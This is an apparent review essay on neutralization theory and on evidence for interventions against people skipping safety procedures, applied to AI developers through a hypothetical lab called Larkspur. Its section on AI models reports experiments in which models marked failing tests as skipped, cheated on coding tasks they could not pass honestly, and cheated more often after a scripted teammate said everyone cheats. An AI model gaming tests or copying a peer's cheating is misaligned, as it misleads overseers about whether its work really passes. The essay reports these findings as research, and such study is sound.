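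Whether the excuse comes before or after the violation affects what a company can achieve by discrediting it. If an engineer needs an excuse before she can skip an evaluation, discrediting the excuse should prevent some skipped evaluations. If she skips the evaluation for the bonus and finds the excuse afterwards, discrediting the excuse would come too late for that launch, though it might make her less willing to skip another evaluation.

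### Two histories with the same survey result

Sykes and Matza accepted that people use excuses after an act to protect themselves from blame. They also claimed that excuses come before the act and make it possible. Copes and Maruna read the original theory as requiring the excuse to come first.

A survey taken at one moment can't confirm that excuses cause violations. For example, Larkspur couldn't confirm this by questioning 100 engineers in December about the excuse that a deadline left them no choice.

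| | Skipped an evaluation this year | Didn't skip one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the excuse | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Reject the excuse | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Half of those who accept the excuse have skipped an evaluation, compared with a tenth of the others. One possible explanation is that the same 40 engineers already accepted the excuse in January, and accepting it made them more willing to skip evaluations.

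In another possible history, only 27 engineers accepted the excuse in January, and it had no effect on whether they skipped evaluations. Seven of those 27 skipped an evaluation during the year, as did 19 of the other 73, or 26 per cent of each group. Afterwards, 13 of those 19 felt uncomfortable about skipping it and adopted the excuse. By December, 40 engineers (27 + 13) accepted the excuse, and 20 of them (7 + 13) had skipped an evaluation, as in the table.

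Scenario surveys can't show whether the excuse or the violation came first, even though they ask what people would do in future. A respondent who reads about Pekka and his USB drive may have copied a customer database himself last month, expect to do it again, and already have an excuse for it.

The criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research on neutralization theory in 2005. They thought the theory had only mixed support because researchers had used it to explain why people start offending, and they asked how anyone could neutralize an act they hadn't yet committed. In their view, excuses help explain why some offenders carry on and others stop. They also warned, as Kaptein and van Helvoort point out, that overlap between techniques may be one reason studies disagree.

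Maruna and Copes ask whether people can excuse a violation before committing it. People can, since anyone who has planned to call in sick has prepared an excuse in advance. But their main suggestion, that excuses cause later violations rather than the first, is plausible. Larkspur's engineer might skip her first evaluation simply because she ran out of time, and the excuse she found afterwards would make it easier to skip the second.

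### Following the same people over time

Researchers can better judge whether excuses come before or after violations by questioning the same people more than once. Among people who broke rules equally often at the start, they check whether those who accepted more excuses went on to break more rules. They also test the reverse, whether people who broke more rules came to accept more excuses than others who had accepted them equally at the start.

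Three studies of young people used data of this kind, and their results conflict. *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship* (Morris and Copes, 2012) used the Denver Youth Survey and found that accepting excuses predicted delinquency more robustly than delinquency predicted accepting excuses. Many of the effects differed by type of delinquency.

Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, followed juveniles from age 12 to 16. They found four stable groups, and those that accepted more excuses also committed more offences. Their statistical modelling suggested that accepting excuses caused the offending. But the two measures ran in parallel, so it is hard to tell which changed first. If neither did, something else, such as impulsiveness, could be keeping both high or low.

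*Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite, using data on 626 people in the New Hampshire Youth Study. Attitudes and behaviour influenced each other to some extent, but behaviour affected attitudes much more than the reverse.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Rebellon and colleagues measured attitudes to delinquency in general. A boy can think stealing is wrong and still accept an excuse for it, as Sykes and Matza believed most delinquents did. The result from Rebellon and colleagues matters more for the survey by Vance and colleagues, in which the strongest predictor of intention was whether employees thought the act was wrong. Their past behavior may have strongly influenced that belief.

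None of these studies can detect an excuse that an engineer thinks of only an hour before acting on it. The participants were also teenagers, most of whom had no career to lose.

Security researchers have rarely followed the same employees over time. TU Darmstadt's *Fridays bring the frivolity* describes a 2024 paper in which Cram, D'Arcy and Benlian urged them to do so, to learn why the same person is sometimes careless with data and sometimes not. Comparing different people doesn't answer that question. Suppose Anna accepts many excuses and breaks ten rules a month, while Ben accepts few and breaks two. A survey would show that the person who accepts more excuses breaks more rules. But if Anna breaks ten rules even in months when she accepts no excuses, changing her mind about them wouldn't reduce her violations.

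For *Predicting employee information security policy compliance on a daily basis* (2019), D'Arcy and Teh repeatedly surveyed 138 professionals as they went about their work. Stress from security rules was associated with frustration and fatigue, which were in turn associated with excuses, but that doesn't show whether the excuse comes before the violation.

People's reasons can also change while their habits stay the same. In *Toward a Theory of Information Systems Security Behaviors of Organizational Employees*, Karjalainen, Sarker and Siponen (2019) observed that employees' reasons for how they chose passwords, locked their computers and used USB devices changed over time. An employee who gives an excuse for a habit today may therefore have started it for a different reason.

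### Employees who didn't feel guilty

The most direct challenge to the theory in information security is a Finnish doctoral dissertation, Vestman's *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä* (2020), which examines how researchers in the field have applied it. The dissertation was supervised by Mikko Siponen, who co-wrote the best-known survey in support of the theory, so the challenge does not come from a rival school.

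Vestman interviewed 24 employees about breaking security rules. They gave five main explanations:

- they couldn't remember everything, such as all their passwords
- they didn't know the rule
- they didn't understand it
- they lacked the skill to follow it
- they were in a hurry

Vestman compared these with the distinction between justifications and excuses that the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman drew in 1968. In a justification, a person accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong. In an excuse, in their narrower sense of the word, the person admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility. She concluded that her interviewees were mostly making excuses of this kind, and that employees don't necessarily use Sykes and Matza's techniques.

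She found no sign that the interviewees had argued with themselves before breaking a rule, and little sign of strong guilt. One said that nobody loses sleep over it. Another described no moral struggle that an excuse could have resolved. While cursing at having to invent another long password, this interviewee heard a colleague say that he just put a running number at the end, tried it, and found that it worked.

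Vestman's explanation is that following security rules hasn't become a social norm. Colleagues don't shun someone for having a weak password, so employees feel no shame about breaking the rule and don't need an excuse for it.

Her interviews can't show whether the excuses came before or after the violations either. She acknowledges that people were describing past events, which makes it hard to say whether they would use the same explanations in advance. People could also easily forget a brief struggle with their conscience. Part of the dispute is about labels, because Sykes and Matza's "denial of responsibility" already includes blaming one's circumstances.

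More importantly, most of the five explanations describe mistakes or inability rather than bypassing. Haste is the explanation most relevant to a launch, and the one that divided Vestman's interviewees. It seemed acceptable when an employee was trying to keep the organisation running, but one interviewee objected that no law says you may break it a little if you're in a hurry. Vestman thinks haste needs more research, partly because people who use it as an excuse usually have to explain why they were in a hurry.

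### From intentions to actions

Scenario surveys measure what people say they would do, and people don't always do it. In 2002, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined earlier reviews covering 422 studies of many kinds of behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, which means intention accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in what people did.

This weakens the office findings considerably. In Siponen and Vance's survey, the appeal to higher loyalties had a correlation of 0.66 with intention. If the excuse affects behaviour only through intention, and intention predicts rule-breaking about as well as it predicts other behaviour, the correlation between the excuse and actual violations would be

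0.66 × 0.53 ≈ 0.35.

The excuse would then account for about 12 per cent of the variation in violations, compared with 44 per cent of the variation in intentions. Even 12 per cent may be too high, since intention had no significant relation to clicking on phishing emails in the hospital study by Jalali and colleagues.

Defenders can reply that intentions still affect behaviour. In 2006, Webb and Sheeran analysed 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. If following security rules resembles the mostly health-related behaviour in these experiments, a course that reduces the intention to break rules might have roughly half as large an effect on behaviour.

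Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2016) give a more practical defence of studying intentions, which is that measuring actual behaviour would have been impossible in their setting. Employees seldom let researchers observe them abusing computer systems. This is a good reason to use scenarios, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### Answers from the same questionnaire

The way people answer questions can also inflate the correlation between excuses and intentions. For example, someone who wants to look honest will both reject the excuse and deny intending the violation.

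The size of the distortion depends on how much of each score comes from habit. Suppose the real correlation between accepting excuses and intending to break rules is r, and a shared habit accounts for a fraction m of the variation in each score. If the habit has nothing to do with people's real views, the survey will find a correlation of

(1 − m) × r + m.

If the real correlation is 0.3 and a habit accounts for 20 per cent of each score, the measured correlation would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. With no real correlation, it would still be 0.2. If habit accounts for only 1 per cent, 0.3 becomes 0.31 and the problem is trivial. Siponen and Vance estimated 1 per cent for the questions they could check, which did not include the one about intention.

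Researchers can reduce the distortion by asking about excuses one week and intentions another. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of the story, as Willison, Warkentin and Johnston did. If people answer differently when the company in the story treats its staff unfairly, a habit of ticking "agree" can't be the cause, because people with that habit were equally likely to read either version.

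In their study of future auditors, Trinkle and colleagues randomly assigned the excuse each student read before answering. Their result about blaming a supervisor, though fragile, is the best evidence from a workplace scenario that an excuse can make a violation more likely. But the researchers supplied the excuses, so the study did not test whether people think of one unprompted before they act.

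A more convincing test would weaken some employees' excuses and then record what they do, which Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance tried with passwords. Most likely, excuses and violations each lead to the other. People sometimes excuse a violation after committing it, and the excuse then makes the next violation easier.

### From shared passwords to skipped evaluations

An excuse that causes office workers to share passwords might have little to do with why an engineer at an AI developer skips an evaluation. The engineer usually knows far more about her work than an office worker knows about security. Vestman's interviewees could say that they were laymen who didn't understand the technology. An expert on dangerous-capability tests can't easily say that, but she can argue that a particular test doesn't suit a particular model, and few of her colleagues could prove her wrong. She is more likely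 to be right because of her expertise, which also makes a bad excuse more persuasive.

A staff member at an AI developer may even have helped to write the rule. Vestman thought that employees didn't feel fully responsible for violations partly because they had no say in the security systems they had to use. Someone who drafted the evaluation policy can't claim she had no say, but she can propose an amendment or decide that the drafters never meant the rule to cover a model like Heron. Office surveys include hardly anyone in this position, because few employees can reinterpret the password policy.

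Money may also weigh more heavily on AI staff than on an office employee who shares a password, which typically saves a few minutes. Suppose Larkspur is worth $1 billion and the engineer owns 0.2 per cent of it, or $2 million in shares. A two-day delay that costs the company $200,000 costs her $400. A disaster would wipe out her shares, but if the chance of one is 1 in 100,000, her expected loss is only $20. Neither sum would change many people's minds. But if investors are watching the launch and missing the date lowers Larkspur's value by 1 per cent, she loses $20,000.

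Surveys also don't measure belief in a mission. Someone can agree that it is all right to break a policy "to get a job done" without believing that the job is to keep a dangerous technology out of careless hands. Researchers would need new questions to find out whether that belief makes staff more careful or gives them a better excuse for breaking policy.

The theory of excuses could fit AI developers better than offices because the possible harm is more severe. If Vestman is right, few people feel bad about a weak password, so few need an excuse for it. An engineer who believes that an untested model could help somebody kill thousands of people has far more to feel guilty about and would presumably need a much better excuse. Colleagues who think such disasters are unrealistic would need none. Surveys about passwords could therefore underestimate the importance of excuses among staff who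 fear these disasters and be uninformative about staff who don't.

The harm is also rare, so people seldom learn from experience that an excuse is bad. If one skipped evaluation in 10,000 leads to harm, an engineer who skips one every month for ten years has about a 99 per cent chance of never seeing any harm, and she could sincerely say that nobody has ever been hurt.

Requests from managers may be the most important difference, since managers overruled or hurried their staff in six of the documented cases at OpenAI. Most survey researchers assume that the person with the excuse also breaks the rule. At Larkspur, the director may believe that a rival is about to release something worse, while the engineer who ships Heron believes only that she should do what her director asks. A researcher who questioned only her would record a denial of responsibility and miss the appeal to higher loyalties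 behind the director's request.

Because of these differences, the office findings are more likely to hold at AI developers in direction than in size. People who readily accept excuses for breaking safety rules probably break more rules, wherever they work. But the correlation of 0.66 among Finnish office workers can't be used to estimate the correlation at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What AI practitioners say about responsibility

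For a 2022 study of how people who build AI think about harm, David Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The contributors drew on the principle that anyone may use open-source software for any purpose. They also tended to see technology as neutral and its development as inevitable.

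The contributors' claim that the technology is inevitable implies that one person's decision to help build it makes no difference, which is close to saying that a rival will release first. Their claim that it is neutral puts the blame on whoever misuses it. But they weren't breaking any rule by writing the code, so their reasons are evidence of how people defend building something risky, not of how they justify bypassing a procedure. They were also volunteers, without the launch deadlines and shares that employees have.

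Widder and Dawn Nafus came closer to commercial AI in 2023, when they published interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought it wasn't their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, because each of them worked on one component of a system that many other people would handle. Vestman heard something similar from office workers who felt that they weren't solely responsible. The AI engineers may be right, since someone who supplies one component often can't know how a customer will use the finished product.

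Another study by Widder and colleagues from the same year collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. Many had concerns they lacked the power to resolve, and job insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what they could do. This fits the documented record at OpenAI better than the theory of excuses does, because staff who object and lose the argument don't need to persuade themselves that the rule doesn't matter.

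No one seems to have directly tested whether excuses cause violations at the companies that train the most capable models. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover both which excuses their staff accept and whether they have bypassed a safety procedure. Any claim about how common these excuses are at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is therefore inferred from other workplaces or from the few cases that became public.

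### AI models that produce the same excuses

In 2026, Ozer and Nti gave seven AI models work dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. The models took the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves, but in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress. Among the models that took shortcuts, the shortcut answers contained an average of 3.23 techniques of neutralization (the classic excuses), compared with 0.02 in the honest answers. Denial of responsibility appeared in 98 per cent of the shortcut answers and the defence of necessity in 94 per cent.

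The models' answers poorly predicted their behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in its answers to 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that could not be passed honestly.

A later experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), put models in teams with a scripted teammate. In some teams, the teammate announced that it had cheated on its own task and that everyone did so. Among the models that then cheated, 13.7 per cent described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate said nothing. The cheating rate rose only from 62.9 to 66.2 per cent.

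Because the experiments used random assignment, they are stronger evidence about cause than anything in the office research, but only for models. Models learn from human writing, which contains many excuses, so they could reproduce the wording without having any guilt to remove. The experiments show that Sykes and Matza's categories describe the models' excuses well, but not why a person at an AI developer would skip an evaluation. Ozer and colleagues also caution that AI agents aren't people.

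## Interventions whose effects have been measured

Surveys can't establish why people break rules, but an employer can change something and count what its staff do afterwards. Researchers have run many such trials in offices and hospitals. Apparently none has tested a safety procedure at an AI developer, so applying the results there is an inference. The largest trials are about phishing emails, which people mostly fall for by mistake. Trials that target people's excuses for breaking rules are small and mainly record what people say they will do. Hospital trials are often more relevant to an AI launch, because surgical teams are also in a hurry and other people suffer if they miss a step.

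### Awareness training

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial of security training at UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and each employee received a fake phishing email roughly once a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link went straight to a lesson, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, people who clicked saw only an error page.

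On average, the click rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about one click fewer for every 59 emails. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the choice of email had a much larger effect. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. After eight months, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

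More than half of the visits to the lessons ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of the lessons. People who completed an interactive exercise were about 19 per cent less likely to click later than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful already, although Ho and colleagues point out that finishing the plain page of advice brought no such advantage.

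The same employees also had to take an online security course every year, at different times. If the course worked but its effect wore off, people who had just taken it should have clicked less than people who had taken it long ago. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference, even between those who had finished it in the past month and those who were overdue. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because the course dates were not randomly assigned. It also can't rule out a small permanent benefit shared by everybody.

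Other large studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons of this kind could make people more likely to fall for the next phishing email. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain et al., 2024) found a small benefit, but emails that merely warned of consequences worked just as well. Perhaps the lessons teach people little and help mainly as reminders.

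Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of simulated phishing emails, in which everyone who clicked was shown a lesson. Those who clicked in one round had a 20 per cent chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9 per cent for the others. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This may be because employees learned that nothing bad happened when they clicked. Because everyone who clicked got the lesson, the study can't separate its effect from that of the click.

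The results in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) look better. The share of employees who fell for fake emails dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter of the year. But this is a change over time, and less convincing emails could also have produced it. At UC San Diego Health, the choice of email alone could move the click rate by 29 points.

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies and found a similar gap between what training teaches and what people do. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by 1.02 standard deviations, enough to put the typical trained person ahead of about 85 per cent of untrained people. The effect on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained person ahead of about 64 per cent. The plausible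 range for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average could be zero. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, only 33 of the studies measured behaviour, and some of those relied on people's own reports.

Warnings about penalties may make security training more effective. A German energy trading company gave 88 employees one of three versions of its security training and later sent most of them a fake phishing email. After the ordinary version, 40 per cent clicked, about the same as among employees who hadn't attended. After a version that stressed penalties, 19 per cent clicked. The groups had only 25 and 31 people, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). But when inspectors visited the offices, a third of the employees who had been warned about penalties had left confidential papers accessible,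 compared with a sixth of those who had taken the ordinary course, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The San Diego result should concern an AI developer that relies on an annual course. Suppose Larkspur's engineers knowingly skip an evaluation before 10 of every 100 launches. If a course reduced this by about 9.5 per cent, as the San Diego lessons reduced clicking, they would still skip it before about nine. The benefit might be even smaller, because the San Diego lessons taught people to recognise a trick, whereas Larkspur's engineers already know the rule. A course may be worthwhile for new staff who don't know the rule, but a record that every engineer has passed the course is hardly any evidence that they will wait for an evaluation on launch day.

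### Blocks, defaults and easier procedures

Changing the procedure has produced some much larger effects. In one of the best trials, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two American hospitals either to normal practice or to a nearly complete computer block on ordering a blood thinner and an antibiotic that are dangerous together. They reported in 2010 that clinicians who met the block gave up the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the other group.

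However, the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Some patients need both drugs, so a system that stops careless orders will also stop a few justified ones. At an AI developer, a block might similarly delay an urgent security fix because an evaluation server is down. A block therefore needs an emergency exception that is hard enough to use that people don't rely on it routinely.

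A warning that people can dismiss is much less effective than a block. In another trial from the same year, Strom and colleagues tested an alert about a different pair of drugs that clinicians had to answer before continuing. Clinicians who saw this alert gave up the order 25 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw an ordinary warning. A launch form on which an engineer ticks "I understand that the evaluation is incomplete" is similar to this alert, while the block is more like a release system that prevents Heron from shipping without a result.

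People may also respond to a block by finding a way round it. Renaud and Zimmermann (2019), in *Nudging folks towards stronger password choices*, note that people forced to use strong passwords are more likely to forget and reset them, or to write them down. They tested gentler methods on a real university website. Changing how the page presented the choice did not affect password strength. Passwords became longer and stronger when the site let users keep strong ones for longer before they expired, which gave users the benefit of fewer password changes.

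Safer defaults protect people without having to persuade them, because the protection applies unless they refuse it. In 2021 Google began turning on two-step login for people who hadn't asked for it. In early 2022 it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million accounts and that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. There was no control group, but similar results have been reported for very few training courses.

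Google's experience with its own staff is the closest thing to a measured result at an AI developer. In early 2017 it began requiring employees to log in with a physical security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake page can't give the attacker a usable login. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the requirement began. The count is Google's own, and it concerns ordinary login security, not the testing of models. The keys were also quicker to use than the one-time codes they replaced, so the safer procedure took less effort.

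Hospital staff skip hand cleaning most often when they are busiest, so hospitals offer a good test of whether making a procedure easier improves compliance. From the mid-1990s, Didier Pittet and colleagues at the University of Geneva hospitals encouraged staff to use alcohol hand rub at the bedside, which is faster than walking to a sink and washing. Across more than 20,000 observed occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands, compliance rose from 48 per cent in 1994 to 66 per cent in 1997. Hospital infections fell over the same period.

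The programme also included posters and support from senior managers, and there was no control hospital, so the hand rub may not explain the whole increase. But washing with soap and water stayed about the same, and the increase came from use of the hand rub. If the posters had made people more conscientious, they would probably have washed more too. This is some of the best evidence for the workload view, since the same people followed the rule more often once it took less time. The increase also lasted three years, which is unusual.

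### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is probably the best-studied safety procedure for people under time pressure. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For instance, they confirm the patient's name and the operation and check whether the patient has had antibiotics.

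Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. The rate of death in hospital fell from 1.5 per cent among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8 per cent among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the rate of complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Many hospitals and governments adopted the checklist as a result.

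The study had no control hospitals, so care may have been improving anyway, and the teams knew that researchers were watching. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent, which seems too small a change to have nearly halved the number of deaths by itself. Perhaps the teams also worked better together because they introduced themselves and talked through the operation.

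When the Canadian province of Ontario introduced surgical checklists across its hospitals, the benefit almost disappeared. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The plausible range for the change in the odds of death was from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise, which is consistent with a useful benefit but not with one close to the original result.

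Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain, since their death rate before the checklist was lower than the original eight hospitals' rate after it. Many teams may also not have really used the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they completed it, and nearly all reported almost perfect figures, but such figures can be unreliable. At one American children's hospital, the records for 142 operations showed that every team had completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut. Observers found that the teams had carried out an average of 4 of the 13 checks in that part, and that no team had done them all.

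Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied a surgical checklist at a Dutch university hospital. The odds of death were less than half what they had been before the checklist was introduced when teams completed all of it, but no better than before when they completed only part of it or none. Completing the checklist may not explain this difference, because teams are also more likely to finish it during a calm, routine operation. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they are unlikely to have measured everything that makes an operation hectic.

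Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) dealt with this problem better in a Norwegian trial. They introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one after another in random order, and used the specialties still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could have been chance. The checklist probably prevents harm, at least where people introduce it carefully, but requiring everyone to tick it off doesn't guarantee the benefit.

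An AI developer could easily get Ontario's result. If Larkspur orders every team to complete a launch checklist and publishes the completion rate, the rate will probably approach 100 per cent within months. The red team may still log three days of work instead of two weeks. Someone would have to compare a sample of the forms with the logs, or sit in on the tests, to know whether the teams had done the work they ticked off.

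### Training people to speak up

Checklists partly rely on junior staff telling a senior colleague that something is wrong. Hospitals for American military veterans trained surgical teams to do this, using methods from aviation. The teams learned to hold briefings before operations and to challenge one another about risks. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that hadn't yet. Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent a year in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others.

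The trained hospitals started with a higher adjusted death rate, though. Their rate fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000, while the rate in the untrained hospitals fell from 15 to 14. Some of the larger fall may have been a return to normal after a bad period. The training also included checklists, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from people speaking up.

In 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested more directly whether training makes people speak up, with 71 practising anaesthetists. About half, chosen at random, attended a 50-minute workshop on how to challenge a colleague. All 71 then took part in a simulated operation in which a surgeon, another anaesthetist and a nurse each did something questionable. The workshop made no significant difference to how often they objected. Participants later said they had been unsure of the problem, had respected the other person's experience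 or had worried about the other person's reaction, which a short workshop for the anaesthetist can't change. A smaller trial that taught trainee anaesthetists specifically how to challenge a superior had a better result.

People report problems when it is easy and offends nobody. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout a 15-month study, and that their reports were enough to detect new attacks quickly. Those reports took one click and concerned strangers, whereas someone who reports that their director has relabelled Heron as an update could lose a friend or a promotion.

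In the best-known cases at OpenAI, staff had already raised concerns about monitoring and hurried tests, and their managers went ahead anyway, so training more people to object wouldn't have helped much. None of these trials tested training managers to respond well or requiring them to answer in writing.

### Training against excuses

Siponen and Vance's survey suggests a different kind of training, in which the trainer rebuts people's excuses before they use them. *Don't Even Think About It!* (Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues, 2018) tested short messages of this kind on a panel of working adults. Participants read a training message and then a story about a security policy, and said whether they would comply. Messages that rebutted an excuse strongly reduced the intention to break the policy. An explanation of why the policy mattered had a weak effect, and a statement that other employees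 wouldn't break it had none. When the story suggested an excuse, only the rebuttal reduced the intention to break the policy.

That last result is relevant to launch week, when engineers hear ready-made excuses from others, such as a director who says every morning that "everyone is counting on us." In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, from 2013, a message rebutting excuses for breaking a password policy worked about as well as a message about penalties. Both experiments measured only people's intentions, immediately after they had read the message.

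Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, tested the idea at an office of a multinational energy company in the United Arab Emirates. Interviews there had shown that most employees knew about the password policy but couldn't remember what it required. Many used their own name or a relative's as a password because it was easy to remember. The IT staff believed their software prevented weak passwords, but it missed names from other languages and couldn't detect when people reused a password.

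Of the office's 98 employees, 87 came to a 90-minute session led by one of the researchers. In every session, employees learned what makes a password strong, discussed the strengths and weaknesses of their own passwords in small groups and watched the trainer demonstrate a memory aid for creating better ones. Twenty-one of them received only this training. The other 66 also heard why eight common excuses don't justify a weak password, and saw what a stolen password could do to the company and to themselves. The trainer also presented the memory aid to this group as a rebuttal to the excuse that strong passwords take too long, since it is a quick way to make one you can remember.

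Employees filled in the same questionnaire just before and after the session. After adjustment for their earlier answers, the larger group was significantly less willing to accept five of the eight excuses: denial of responsibility, denial of injury, the defence of necessity, condemnation of the condemners and the appeal to higher loyalties. The extra training accounted for 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in these answers and about 10 per cent of the variation in the intention to use strong passwords. It had no clear effect on the belief that people may choose any password they like, or on two excuses that compare the violation with something worse.

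The effect on denial of responsibility was the weakest of the five and would not be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. This matters because denial of responsibility includes "my director told me to," which is probably the hardest excuse for an employee to give up.

Three weeks later, the researchers sent the questionnaire to the larger group again. Acceptance of most excuses was still lower than before the session, and people reported using stronger passwords. But only 20 people replied, and those who had forgotten or disliked the training may not have responded. The researchers also didn't question the comparison group again.

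There are other reasons for caution. Employees chose whichever session fit their schedule, so the groups may have differed in ways the first questionnaire missed, although their answers to it were similar. Nobody checked employees' actual passwords. Employees who have just heard a trainer explain why an excuse is unacceptable also know which answer is expected. Making the questionnaires anonymous reduces the pressure to give that answer, but people may still want to agree with a trainer they liked.

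The study is still the best available test of this training. The trainer told people that lack of time was a bad excuse and also gave them a faster method, so that the excuse was no longer true. Larkspur could do the same by cutting the evaluation from two days to two hours and then explaining why nobody may skip it. If the evaluation still took two days and the launch date didn't move, telling staff that lack of time is a bad excuse would mostly annoy them.

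One trial tested whether countering people's excuses changes their behaviour. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, randomly assigned about 830 staff at a large Norwegian hospital to two versions of a questionnaire, one of which included a message meant to make people uncomfortable about justifying unsafe behaviour. The hospital's staff then received a fake phishing email. Of those who had completed the version with the message, 44 per cent (14 of 32) clicked, compared with 65 per cent (22 of 34) of those who had completed the other version.

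A fall of 21 points would be far better than any result in San Diego, but the groups were tiny because few people answered the questionnaire. A rough calculation gives a plausible range from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 44. Among the 753 staff who hadn't answered either version, 53 per cent clicked, which is 12 points different from the other group that never saw the message. This suggests that a 21-point gap between such small groups is unreliable. A trial would need about 85 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real 21-point difference.

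Phishing may also be the wrong test for this kind of training, since people who click by mistake haven't used an excuse. A better trial would count something people do knowingly, such as sharing a login or approving a colleague's code without reading it.

### The results side by side

The table lists randomised trials with observed outcomes first, then non-randomised studies, then studies of intentions. The two small or simulated trials come after the larger ones.

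| Intervention | Comparison | What researchers measured | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons after a phishing click, US health workers | Random group with no lessons | Observed clicks | 1.7 points fewer | Average over eight months |
| Near-complete block on a risky drug combination | Random group with normal practice | Observed orders given up | 57% against 14% | Only tested while the block was on |
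| Surgical checklist, Norway | Specialties still waiting, in random order | Recorded complications | 19.9% to 11.5% | Not followed after the trial |
| Workshop on speaking up, anaesthetists | Random group with no workshop beforehand | Observed objections in a simulation | No significant difference | Tested once |
| Message against excuses, Norwegian hospital | Random, but few took part | Observed clicks | 44% against 65%, possibly chance | One email |
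| Surgical team training, US veterans' hospitals | Hospitals not yet trained | Recorded deaths | 18% fall against 7% | Annual figures |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Same hospitals before | Recorded deaths | 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly chance | Three months |
| Surgical checklist, eight countries | Same hospitals before | Recorded deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | Months after introduction |
| Bedside hand rub, Geneva | Same hospitals before | Observed hand cleaning | 48% to 66% | Three years |
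| Physical login keys, Google staff | None published | Company's count of phished accounts | None | More than a year |
| Messages against excuses, working adults | Other messages | Stated intentions | Strong reduction | Measured immediately |
| Password training against excuses, energy company | Similar training without the rebuttals, not random | Stated intentions and acceptance of excuses | 4–10% of the variation, for the excuses that changed and for intention | Three weeks, but only 20 replies and no comparison group |

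## What AI developers have put in place and how it could be tested

By December 2026, AI developers had introduced several measures that might stop staff from bypassing safety procedures, and governments had added a few more. No developer appears to have published a measurement of whether any of them works. Each measure depends on an assumption about why people bypass procedures.

| Measure | Where it applies | What it assumes |
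|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting violations | Anthropic, and large developers under Californian law | Bad news doesn't reach people who could act on it |
| More engineers working on security | OpenAI | Staff don't have enough time |
| A 14-day wait before new models can be used for research | Anthropic | Deadlines are too tight |
| Outside evaluators in the office | Anthropic and OpenAI | Insiders don't expect anyone to catch them, or no longer notice the problem |
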